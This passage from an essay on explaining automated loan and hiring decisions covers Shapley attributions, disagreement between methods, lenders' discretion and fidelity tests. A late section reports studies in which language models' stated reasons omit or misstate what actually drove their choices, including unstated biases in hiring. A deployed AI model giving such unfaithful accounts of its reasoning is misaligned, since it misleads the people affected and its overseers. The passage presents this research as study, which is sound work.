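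The conflict does not arise for models in which every point on a straight line between any two acceptable cases is also acceptable. Every refused applicant then has exactly one nearest acceptable case, which changes gradually with the applicant's details. The lender that adds up points and applies a cut-off uses a model like this.

### Describing the change directly

An explanation can also leave out attributions and describe a change that would have altered the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this for automated decisions under the GDPR, to help people understand decisions, contest them or get a different result in future. The running example has used such statements from the start: with an income of 49, the applicant would have scored 110, which answers the question left open by the attribution of −13.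 The EU's top court has since accepted that this form of explanation can be sufficient.

A counterfactual explanation usually describes the nearest case that would have passed, and which case is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the lender uses straight-line distance, with income in thousands and history in years. For the applicant, who has an income of 40 and 4 years of history, the nearest passing case has an income of about 42.8 and 8.2 years of history. If the lender counts history in months instead, the nearest passing case has an income of about 48.9 and a history of 4 years and 1 month. Both explanations are true of the same model, but an applicant following the first would mainly wait, while one following the second would mainly try to earn more.

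There can also be ties. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that accepts every point on or outside a circle. Someone at the centre is equally far from every point on the circle, so there are infinitely many nearest answers. If they move slightly away from the centre, only one of those answers is nearest.

A lender could avoid choosing a single answer by reporting the responsiveness score that Cheon and colleagues propose, which is the proportion of feasible changes to one input that lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor could reduce the number of loans to two, one or none. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't choose it. However, the score treats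 all feasible changes as equally likely, so if the lender allowed for incomes of up to a billion, income would score close to 1 for nearly everyone who needed a higher income to be approved.

The hardest cases for this approach are people who can't make any change that works. Cheon and colleagues construct an example in which the most accurate model approves people under 60 who have enough savings and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. It would be false to tell a 62-year-old that saving more would help, and a search limited to feasible changes would find nothing. They would withhold the usual list of reasons from such applicants and alert the developers or a regulator. That protects applicants from useless advice, but an unrestricted search would have found that the 62-year-old would have been approved if they were under 60. The applicant can't act on that finding but can use it to challenge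 the refusal.

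## How much the answer depends on who computes it

Lenders usually choose the method, settings, comparison group and model themselves, and they have an interest in the result, since a refused applicant may complain, sue or go elsewhere. Even the formula 2 × income + 3 × history leaves a lender plenty of room. Here are four ways to explain the applicant's score of 92, all arithmetically correct:

| What the lender calculates | Income | History |
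|---|---|---|
| Points per extra thousand or extra year (the gradient) | 2 | 3 |
| The gradient times the applicant's own values | 80 | 12 |
| Shapley value, compared with the average applicant | −30 | −3 |
| Shapley value, compared with applicants who just passed | −4 | −15 |

Credit history ranks first in the top and bottom rows, and income ranks first in the middle two. If the lender counted credit history in months, its gradient would fall to 0.25, and income would rank first in the top row too.

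### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much attribution methods disagree when applied to trained models. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all the interviewees thought that the sizes of attributions from different methods weren't comparable, and instead compared the top-ranked inputs, their order and their signs.

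The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top three inputs are income, history and debt, and another's are income, debt and rent. Feature agreement is 2/3, because the lists share two inputs. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only income holds the same position in both. Sign agreement counts the shared inputs that move the prediction in the same direction in both, and signed rank agreement counts those that also hold the same position. The last two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order any set of inputs the user chooses.

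Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to the same models: Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, the two gradient methods in the table, SmoothGrad and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case, and LIME fits a simple additive formula to the model's outputs for such copies. One model was a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants whom a tool called COMPAS had rated for their risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of this network's inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

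The methods agreed more on which inputs were in the top five, but that is a weak test with only seven inputs. Any two top-fives must share at least three inputs, and two chosen at random would share 71% on average. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs. In a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top regions when explaining how a model classified photographs.

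Sampling noise can't account for much of this, because the researchers calculated exact Shapley values for the COMPAS data and ran the sampling methods until the results settled. A better explanation is that the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the first pair disagreed with the second. In an additive formula like the lender's, SmoothGrad equals the gradient, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals the gradient times the input.

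*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they address the same kind of question but differ in how they handle missing inputs or interactions. It then looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't do much to limit the lender's discretion. A duty to give "principal reasons" doesn't specify which of the quantities to rank, so a lender can see the ranking each one produces before choosing.

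There is also no professional convention to hold the lender to. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. According to the paper's appendix, these were the cases where the two methods' rankings matched best, yet participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When participants preferred one explanation, they often cited the method's theory or the date of its paper, or said that the result matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, because an explanation is most useful when a model is doing something unexpected.

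Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, two measured fidelity, and five had no way to resolve them. The group is small, but its members had no obvious stake in the answers. A lender with a stake could choose almost any of these methods and give a defensible reason for it.

### Two runs, two rankings

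The same method can rank a decision's inputs differently from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the applicant and the method the same and changed only the random sample of people used to fill in missing inputs. In their opening example, a model refuses Alice a loan. One run lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, and the next lists her savings, checking account and credit history instead.

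The researchers used samples of 100 people, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. They looked closely at one type of neural network, the least stable of the models they tested. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On the German credit data, the usual leading input came first in about 96% of runs, so the problem depends heavily on the data. It tends to be worst when several inputs have attributions of similar size, because a small change can then reverse their order. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

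A lender could exploit this variation without altering anything. If income ranks first in 30% of runs and history in the other 70%, a lender that runs the software five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one run with income first. It could then truthfully report that run as the output of a standard method.

Some ways of stabilising the result also change what it measures. Replacing the random sample with a few typical profiles makes repeated runs much more alike. But with a decision tree trained on the borrowers' data, the top three inputs then differed substantially from those based on the full dataset in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples. A lender that advertised consistent explanations might have achieved that consistency by changing what the explanations measure.

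### The same refusal from another model

The lender also chooses the model, and that choice can change the reasons given for a decision. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model, logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP rankings only where all five models made the same prediction. In 76.8% of comparisons, at least one of the top three inputs differed.

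That figure sounds worse than it is, because an input that slips from third to fourth place is enough to count. Only 8.0% of comparisons had no top-three input in common. A further experiment used a stricter test, a rank correlation below 0.5:

| Models compared | Substantially different rankings |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 34.4% |
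| Linear and tree-based | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 48.8% |

The models in the main study were only roughly equal in accuracy, at 79% for logistic regression and about 82% for the others. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, but retraining the same type can also change how correlated inputs rank. In breast cancer data that Caraker and colleagues analysed, it did so 28% to 48% of the time for four pairs of measurements.

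Using census data, Thackshanaramana compared explanations for 200 people whose income a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression predicted identically. The tree model's main reasons were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the regression's were education, sex and age. An organisation worried about a discrimination claim would probably prefer the tree model's list. But "relationship" takes values such as "husband", so the tree model could still have been using sex.

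Each list may be entirely accurate about its own model. That makes the lender's choice of model harder to object to than rerunning the software, because the lender chooses before anyone applies and can say it picked the model for its accuracy.

Instead of ranking inputs, some explanations describe a change that would have reversed the prediction, and whoever computes them can also choose which change to report. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 different changes of this kind for each person in the German credit data. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression.

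### When the explainer has something to lose

Everything so far is possible with honest calculations. Researchers have also shown that a biased model can be made to receive innocuous attributions.

Bordt and colleagues argue that even choices made in good faith about how to compute an explanation can cause problems. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for errors in a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. When there are several plausible explanations, the developer can learn from all of them, but the bank can send the one that is hardest to contest.

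They argue, roughly, that an explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. The bank has little incentive to reveal anything that could be used against it, and an applicant who is refused once has no chance to learn over time whether the bank's explanations are reliable. For a complex model, they argue, there is no uniquely correct explanation to check the bank's version against. The bank controls the method, its settings, the reference data and the model, so it can find an explanation that suits it and that nobody can show to be wrong. An examiner with enough access to test the explanation can test the model for discrimination directly and doesn't need the explanation.

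The weakest step in the argument is the claim that no single explanation is correct. It holds for a vague question such as "What were the reasons?", but "Would an income of 49 have passed?" has one right answer for any given model. A bank can still choose which true answers to give.

The lender's and applicant's interests also partly overlap. A lender may well want an applicant who narrowly missed approval to return with a better application, even if it doesn't want them to discover a postcode penalty. The experiments here show how much a lender could influence the answer, not that any lender has done so. I would still expect a legal duty to be written with lenders who might do so in mind.

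*XAudit* (2022) partly answers the claim that explanations are redundant. In its experiments, explanations considerably reduced the average number of times an auditor had to query a model. But the paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work, and an auditor of an uncooperative bank would worry about those.

### What would limit the discretion

Fixing the method in advance would stop a lender from choosing a method, or a run, after seeing an applicant's results. It helps much less if the lender picks the method, because the lender can try several on last year's refusals and adopt the most convenient one. A regulator could pick the method instead, but would have to decide what counts as a principal reason.

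Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to choose which factors a credit notice should name. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would remove the whole 4. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would assign zero to both factors when either is enough to trigger the same penalty.

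Publishing the settings is easier. The lender would need to disclose the output it explained, how it grouped and filled in the inputs, the baseline, and the size and random seed of any sample. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checking such settings before treating a disagreement as a fault in a method. Hwang and colleagues also propose that organisations report how much the ranking varies over repeated runs, which would show whether the top reason is stable. These disclosures would not correct a slanted baseline, but a regulator could see it.

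*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can control, through training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. If a lender points out that several methods give the same reasons, that agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Even with the published settings, someone else can repeat the calculation only if they can run the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether applicants could check their explanations without access to the model by pooling their decisions and explanations. They considered explanations that give a simple rule and a region around the applicant where the rule should hold. Checking the rule requires other applicants in the same region. If the region covers one person in a million, a pool of 100,000 applicants will probably contain nobody else in it.

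The regions can be far smaller than that. In one artificial dataset with 20 inputs, a linear rule for certain cases either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than about one case in 1.2 billion. These results don't cover Shapley values, but pooled notices would also be of little help in recalculating those, because that requires running the model on combinations of details that may not match any applicant.

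An auditor with access to the model can catch a false calculation, try the baseline the lender avoided, or change only the postcode and see the score drop by 15 points. Bordt and colleagues are right that an auditor who can run the last test doesn't need the lender's explanation. The applicant still needs one, because she can't run the model and may be the only person who knows that her file is wrong. Even with full access, an auditor would struggle to show that a model with good predictions was the wrong one to pick.

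Using a sufficiently simple model removes more of the discretion than any of these measures. With an additive scorecard, there are no interactions to divide among the inputs and no need to sample the orders in which they join. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. The loss in accuracy varies. Logistic regression was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the tree models in Thackshanaramana's study. In Krishna and colleagues' German credit test, it scored 74% against a neural network's 70%, but on only 200 cases. A lender with 20,000 variables might lose more accuracy by using a simple model.

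The lender could still choose a flattering baseline for a scorecard, as the table at the start of this section shows. But it could print the formula and the cut-off in the notice. The applicant could then work out for herself that an income of 49 would have been enough, whichever baseline the lender chose.

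## Experiments on whether attributions match the model

An attribution's fidelity, which much of the literature calls faithfulness, is how well it matches what the model computes. An applicant can check this herself if the model is a two-line formula and she has a printed copy, but if the model has hundreds of inputs, someone has to test it.

Testers usually don't know each input's true contribution, so they have nothing to check an attribution against. What counts as the true contribution also depends on the value function. When a model uses only income, and education is correlated with income, the interventional method gives education 0 and the conditional method gives it 0.4. A test that counts 0.4 as an error assumes that the interventional method is the right one.

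Researchers therefore test the predictions that an attribution implies instead. If income accounts for much of a score, removing income should change the score. Two tests of this kind come from research on text. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the tester removes the inputs that an explanation names. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when the tester removes everything else.

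Suppose a lender adds 10 risk points if either income or credit history is inadequate, and 6 more if debts are high. An applicant with all three problems gets 16 points. One notice names income and another names debts.

| The notice names | Points that disappear if we correct only that input | Points that remain if it is the only problem |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 10 |
| Debts | 6 | 6 |

Debts is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but income is better by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third, infidelity, can all contradict one another this way, and argue that the conflict isn't measurement error. The word "income" on a notice could mean either that the points depended on income or that income was enough to produce them, and nobody can check it without knowing which is meant.

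Infidelity is the average squared error in using the attributions to predict how the output will respond to many changes in the case. This test can be circular. Kernel SHAP minimises almost exactly this kind of error, so it is bound to score best if the tester uses the same changes and weights as it does. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues more generally that some fidelity tests are so similar to a particular attribution method that they mostly measure resemblance to it.

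### Scrambling the model

Many early tests used image recognition, where an attribution is a heat map showing which pixels mattered. People tended to judge these maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a stricter check:

1. Compute the map for a picture with a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
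3. Do the same to the next layer, and carry on until nothing the network learned is left.

If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal when that learning changes. In a second version of the test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network on them. This network memorised over 95% of the false labels but could only guess the labels of new pictures. A map that stayed the same for both networks could not be explaining how pictures relate to their correct labels.

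The plain gradient and GradCAM, which works from a network's later layers, passed both versions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were no longer related to the original ones. The method multiplies a gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the attributions whatever the gradient is. The same could happen with a loan file, where an applicant whose income is very far from the baseline will tend to get a large attribution for income even from a model with random weights.

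*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a version of SHAP for neural networks did respond to random weights. But passing this test is weak evidence that its attributions are correct. If we scrambled the weights 2 and 3 in the lender's formula, a correct attribution would change, but so would one with income and credit history swapped.

Failing the test may not prove much either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight that object whether the network is trained or random. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape. A good map should highlight whichever object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version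 of the test.

### Removing inputs and retraining

A natural test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the network gets worse. But a network may fail on a picture full of grey holes simply because it has never seen one. To avoid this, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted the top-ranked pixels from every picture in the dataset, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicated a better attribution method. They repeated the training five times for each method and each amount of deletion.

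*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran this test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and SHAP did badly. A network retrained without the 70% of pixels that SHAP ranked highest was as accurate as the original. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly, and noted that satisfying axioms such as completeness had not helped it find the pixels that mattered.

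The two kinds of test give quite different pictures of the same methods:

| Method | When the weights are random | When the top pixels are gone |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Map changes | Accuracy falls early |
| SHAP for neural networks | Map changes | Accuracy holds up to 70% |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Accuracy holds up to 70% |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Accuracy holds up to 70% |

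Retraining has its own problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the holes in a picture may reveal something about what was there, so a new network can learn from their positions. The test also favours blurry maps, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that this bias persists. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that smoothness helps. The researchers suspected that the two leading methods had won because their maps were smooth. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, it did about as well as those two, although smoothing a map adds no information about the network.

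A more basic objection is that retraining is the wrong test of why one particular model refused one person, because the new model can use different inputs. Suppose a lender's model reads income and ignores a debt ratio that carries almost the same information. If we delete income and retrain, the new model will use the debt ratio and be nearly as accurate. Income would then appear unimportant, even though it determined every score the original model produced. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until every redundant input was removed. Retraining measures how much irreplaceable information an input carries, which is useful to someone deciding what data to collect.

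### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a model or dataset whose workings they know, which gives them true attributions to compare against. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without them, most metrics give only a rough idea of how one method performs relative to others.

But even a known formula doesn't determine the correct answer key. For the lender's formula, the gradient ranks history first, while the Shapley value can rank income first, so if the tester uses one as the key, the other can fail. Planted answers are better suited to narrower questions, such as whether the software gives zero to an input that the model never reads, or whether it accurately computes the intended quantity.

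Public benchmarks combine many of these tests. *OpenXAI* (2022) offers datasets, attribution methods, metrics and leaderboards. Two of its metrics don't require known correct attributions. They measure how much the output changes when some of the inputs are changed. An attribution method scores well if changing the top-ranked inputs has a large effect on the output and changing the remaining inputs has a small one.

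*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares methods including Kernel SHAP, LIME and feature ablation on 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 inputs. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time and records the change in the output. One of the paper's fidelity metrics also changes inputs and checks whether the output moves as the attribution implies. If this metric uses the same replacement values as feature ablation, it checks that method's attributions against the same output changes used to compute them.

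Pereira and colleagues looked separately at cases that every model got right and cases that every model got wrong. The quality of the explanations didn't consistently depend on whether the prediction was correct. It seemed to depend mainly on how complex the dataset was and how its inputs were distributed. A lender therefore can't assume an explanation tool that did well on a public credit dataset will do well on its own applicants.

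### A test on credit applications

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment for refusal notices. Researchers at Stanford and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, tested commercial and open-source tools on real US credit records.

The data came from a national credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers trained models to predict serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within two years of opening a card. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. Two complex ones, a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network, used all 652. Given one person who defaulted and one who didn't, the boosted-tree model rated the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, compared with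 82% for the logistic regression.

The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name four inputs as the reasons for each refusal. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four from open-source software. Four of the nine tools picked the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the predicted risk most. Two used the largest SHAP values regardless of sign, and three used LIME.

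Blattner and colleagues had no answer key, so they scored fidelity in two ways:

- **Nearest neighbour.** Find another applicant who is as similar as possible on the four named inputs, and check whether the model refuses that person too. If it often approves the neighbours, something other than the four inputs must have mattered.
- **Perturbation.** Change the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and see how far the predicted risk falls.

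They ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs as well, to give a minimum standard.

| Model | Reasons chosen by | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | Applicants brought below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex | Chance | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Largest positive SHAP values | 9% | −7 | 9% |
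| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | Chance | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values did clearly better on both tests. They also beat a harder baseline, in which the researchers changed the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. LIME's choices were not much better than chance, and the worst LIME tool did worse than chance, with 42% of neighbours approved.

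The experiment doesn't show that SHAP is faithful and LIME is not, because it can't fully separate the choice of method from the mistake of ignoring sign. Tools that rank attributions by size alone can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal, even if they calculated the attributions correctly. At least two of the three LIME tools ignored sign, and so did some of the SHAP tools. The model approved up to 24% of neighbours with those SHAP tools, which is worse than the best LIME tool's 20%.

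On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the nearest-neighbour test and LIME did better on the perturbation test. One likely reason is that the tests reward different things. If a tool names education as the reason for a refusal by the model that uses only income, education would look like a good reason on the nearest-neighbour test, because people with similar education tend to have similar incomes and so would mostly be refused too. But changing the education field would not change the decision, so education would fail the perturbation test. The nearest-neighbour test is therefore closer to the conditional idea of a contribution, and the perturbation test is closer to the interventional one.

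### What the lending test implied for notices

The results undermine the claim that nobody can give accurate reasons for a complex model's decisions. The best tools did about as well on the models with 652 inputs as on the logistic regression. But a lender can't assume a tool is accurate because it is well known, since a small choice such as ignoring the sign made a large difference. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of such methods but didn't specify how. One practical way is for a lender to run these two tests on its own model.

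The reasons were much less useful as advice. On the complex models, even the best tool's four changes brought only 15% of refused applicants below the threshold. Some applicants were far above it, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, changing any four usually has little effect.

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies directly for a feasible route to approval within a year. For the boosted-tree model, the routes worked for 36% of applicants on average. One company's routes worked for 98%, but they changed an average of 235 inputs per person, and 28% of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. For about a third of refused applicants, a tool's suggested route and its four reasons shared no inputs. A lender that wants to give both reasons and advice should probably calculate them separately.

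Accurate tools didn't always give the same reasons. On the complex models, two tools that both used positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs. Many of the mismatches were between near-duplicates, such as two measures of monthly balances. Sorting the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as "severe delinquency", raised the overlap to about 2.3.

Notices normally give applicants reasons in broad categories like these. The study couldn't test how companies translate inputs into those reasons because the credit bureau had hidden many of the inputs' names. A lender could still turn a faithful list of four inputs into a misleading notice by choosing poor labels.

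### When the case is a document

Everything so far assumes that a case is a row of separate inputs. But a language model that screens job applicants may read a whole CV, and someone has to decide what counts as one input. It could be a word, a sentence or a section. It could also be a fact, such as having managed a team, which might appear in several places or only be implied.

*ContextCite* (2024) treats parts of the supplied text as the inputs and attributes the model's response to them. It explains the probability that the model would produce that exact response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A tester can delete a passage, recalculate the probability, and treat the drop as that passage's effect.

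Measuring how much deleting a passage lowers the probability of the model's exact response makes sense for checking where a summary got its facts, but it can mislead when the response contains a decision. Suppose the model writes, "No, because the candidate has never led a team." Deleting the passage about the candidate's previous roles might make this sentence far less probable, while the model still answers "No" for some other reason. The passage would then explain the wording of the response but not the rejection. An employer would need to measure how the deletion changes the probability of a "No" in any wording.

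Repetition causes the same problem as two sufficient grounds for a refusal. If a CV mentions a criminal record twice, deleting either mention alone may change nothing. The result also depends on how the tester divides the text, because the effect of deleting a paragraph needn't equal the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences.

Testing attributions to facts rather than passages requires pairs of documents that differ in a known way. *LIBERTy* (2026) creates them for CV screening from a causal diagram in which gender affects an applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. The researchers draw values for each characteristic, then have a language model write a matching personal statement, using 1,235 templates and 990 invented people. Because they know how the characteristics are related, they can work out what the same person's statement would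 have said if one characteristic had been different.

Changing an invented person's gender also changes their likely education and experience, so the planted effect includes any influence gender has through them. An employer who only swapped "he" for "she" would be measuring a different effect, and an attribution could be accurate for one but not the other.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds a step between the document and the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) measured how single sentences in that reasoning affected recommendations on whether to interview applicants for an IT job. It used resampling, which means having the model write the rest of its reasoning many times and comparing how often it recommends an interview. Sentences about qualifications unrelated to the job tended to lower the applicant's chances, even neutral ones such as a remark that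 the person spoke English and Spanish.

### Whether stated reasons name the real influences

People can also ask a language model for its reasons, and the answer reads much like a refusal notice. But the answer is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the decision.

Several experiments look for contradictions between a model's stated reasons and its behaviour. Researchers may add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, in tests of this kind, three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without a reasoning step, but the tests used only hints about the answer a user seemed to want. Researchers also ask logically opposite questions and check whether the model defends the same answer to both with different arguments. *Chain-of-Thought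 Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies the idea to hiring, loans and university admissions. It varies one characteristic across many applications and collects the pairs where the decision changes. If the changes favour one side more often than chance would explain, and the model rarely mentions the characteristic in those cases, the paper reports an unstated bias. It found such biases in the hiring task. The method needs no theory of attribution, because it compares the model's stated reasons with a counterfactual effect. But it works on groups of applications, so it can't show that the characteristic decided any particular one.

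Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often the reason a model gave matched the main influence on its choice in individual cases. They were following up on earlier findings, including those of the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that a model's reasoning can be only loosely connected to what drove its choice. The models they tested chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, with neither option better on all four. After each choice, the model named the attribute it said had mattered most.

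To find out what drove the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a simple formula to 4,800 choices for each model and subject. The formula multiplies each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.5 and efficacy a weight of 1. If the chosen drug is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy, safety contributes 1.5 and efficacy contributes 2. Efficacy is then the main influence on this choice, although safety has the larger weight.

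On new problems, the formula predicted the models' choices 80% of the time, but the attribute the models named matched the formula's main influence only 61% of the time. The match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software choices without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy choices with it. Extended reasoning improved the match on every subject for three of the four model families, but made it worse for the fourth.

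The 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because at most three attributes can favour the chosen option, so a model that named one of those at random would be right at least a third of the time. But the formula got a fifth of the choices wrong, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes rather than the models'. The models avoided obviously bad reasons. When one of a drug's attributes was the symmetry of its packaging, they named it 0.3% of the time.

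Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran an experiment that needed no formula. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. A model chose one and named a fact missing from the profile of another. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one case, a model ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When the profile included a sentence mentioning it, the model chose that film.

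As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In a run with three small open models and four options per question, he looked at the questions where only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rejected option. The missing fact did so 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 8.3. With six options, the difference was no longer clear after he corrected for multiple tests. The study's strongest result also came from the six-option run, where an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the option the model had named than on one it hadn't mentioned. That difference was not clear in the four-option runs. Some of the apparent effect of a stated reason may therefore come from adding any text to a close rival.

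Rastogi also found that in about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact that the model described as missing. If an employer passed on reasons like these, a job applicant might read that she had no management experience when her CV listed five years of it. She could at least recognise that mistake, whereas she couldn't tell if a Shapley value was wrong.

These models are all much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The experiments give a reason to test a model's explanations before using them in notices, and a method for testing them.

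### Whether models can report their own weights

Plunkett (2025) reports in *Self-Interpretability* that language models could accurately state the numerical weights they had learned to give to different attributes. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions that the models hadn't been specially trained to make.

The experiments depend on planting weights that nobody could guess. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a recent version:

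1. Draw random weights for an imaginary character who has to choose between options.
2. Train the model on examples of the character's choices, without ever stating the weights.
3. In a new conversation, ask the model for the weights as numbers, and average its answers over several attempts.

In Freedman and Toni's design, a model could name efficacy as the main reason for choosing a drug because people usually give that reason. Random weights rule this out, and the new conversation prevents the model from working out the weights from its earlier answers.

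The researchers compare the reported weights with both the planted weights and the weights estimated from the model's choices after training. They need both comparisons because training may not instill the planted weights exactly. Suppose the planted weight on price is 60, but the model behaves as if it were 45. A report of 45 then describes the model accurately, even though it differs from the planted weight.

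Plunkett's results don't really conflict with Freedman and Toni's. Plunkett trained models to use specific weights, while Freedman and Toni studied the priorities models already had. The questions also differed, because naming the main influence on one choice requires combining the weights with the details of that case.

For the same reason, even perfectly reported weights would not be an attribution. If a model correctly reported that the lender's formula gives 2 points per thousand of income and 3 per year of history, someone would still need to choose a baseline to calculate how much each input contributed to the score of 92. A model that reads CVs may not have stable weights to report.

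### Findings that survive a change of metric

Most rankings of attribution methods change when the metric changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and others showing that popular fidelity metrics correlate only weakly, so the best method by one metric is often the worst by another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers built an absurdly wrong attribution method, Fake-CAM, which outscored leading methods on existing metrics. A high score on one metric is therefore weak evidence of fidelity, and a vendor that reports only one metric may have chosen it because it gave a good result.

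In the lending experiment, every tool that used the largest positive SHAP values beat chance on both tests when the model was complex. When the model was a logistic regression, SHAP's advantage over LIME depended on the test. A lender can reasonably claim that its four reasons are much better than arbitrary ones, but not that they are the four largest contributions in any absolute sense.

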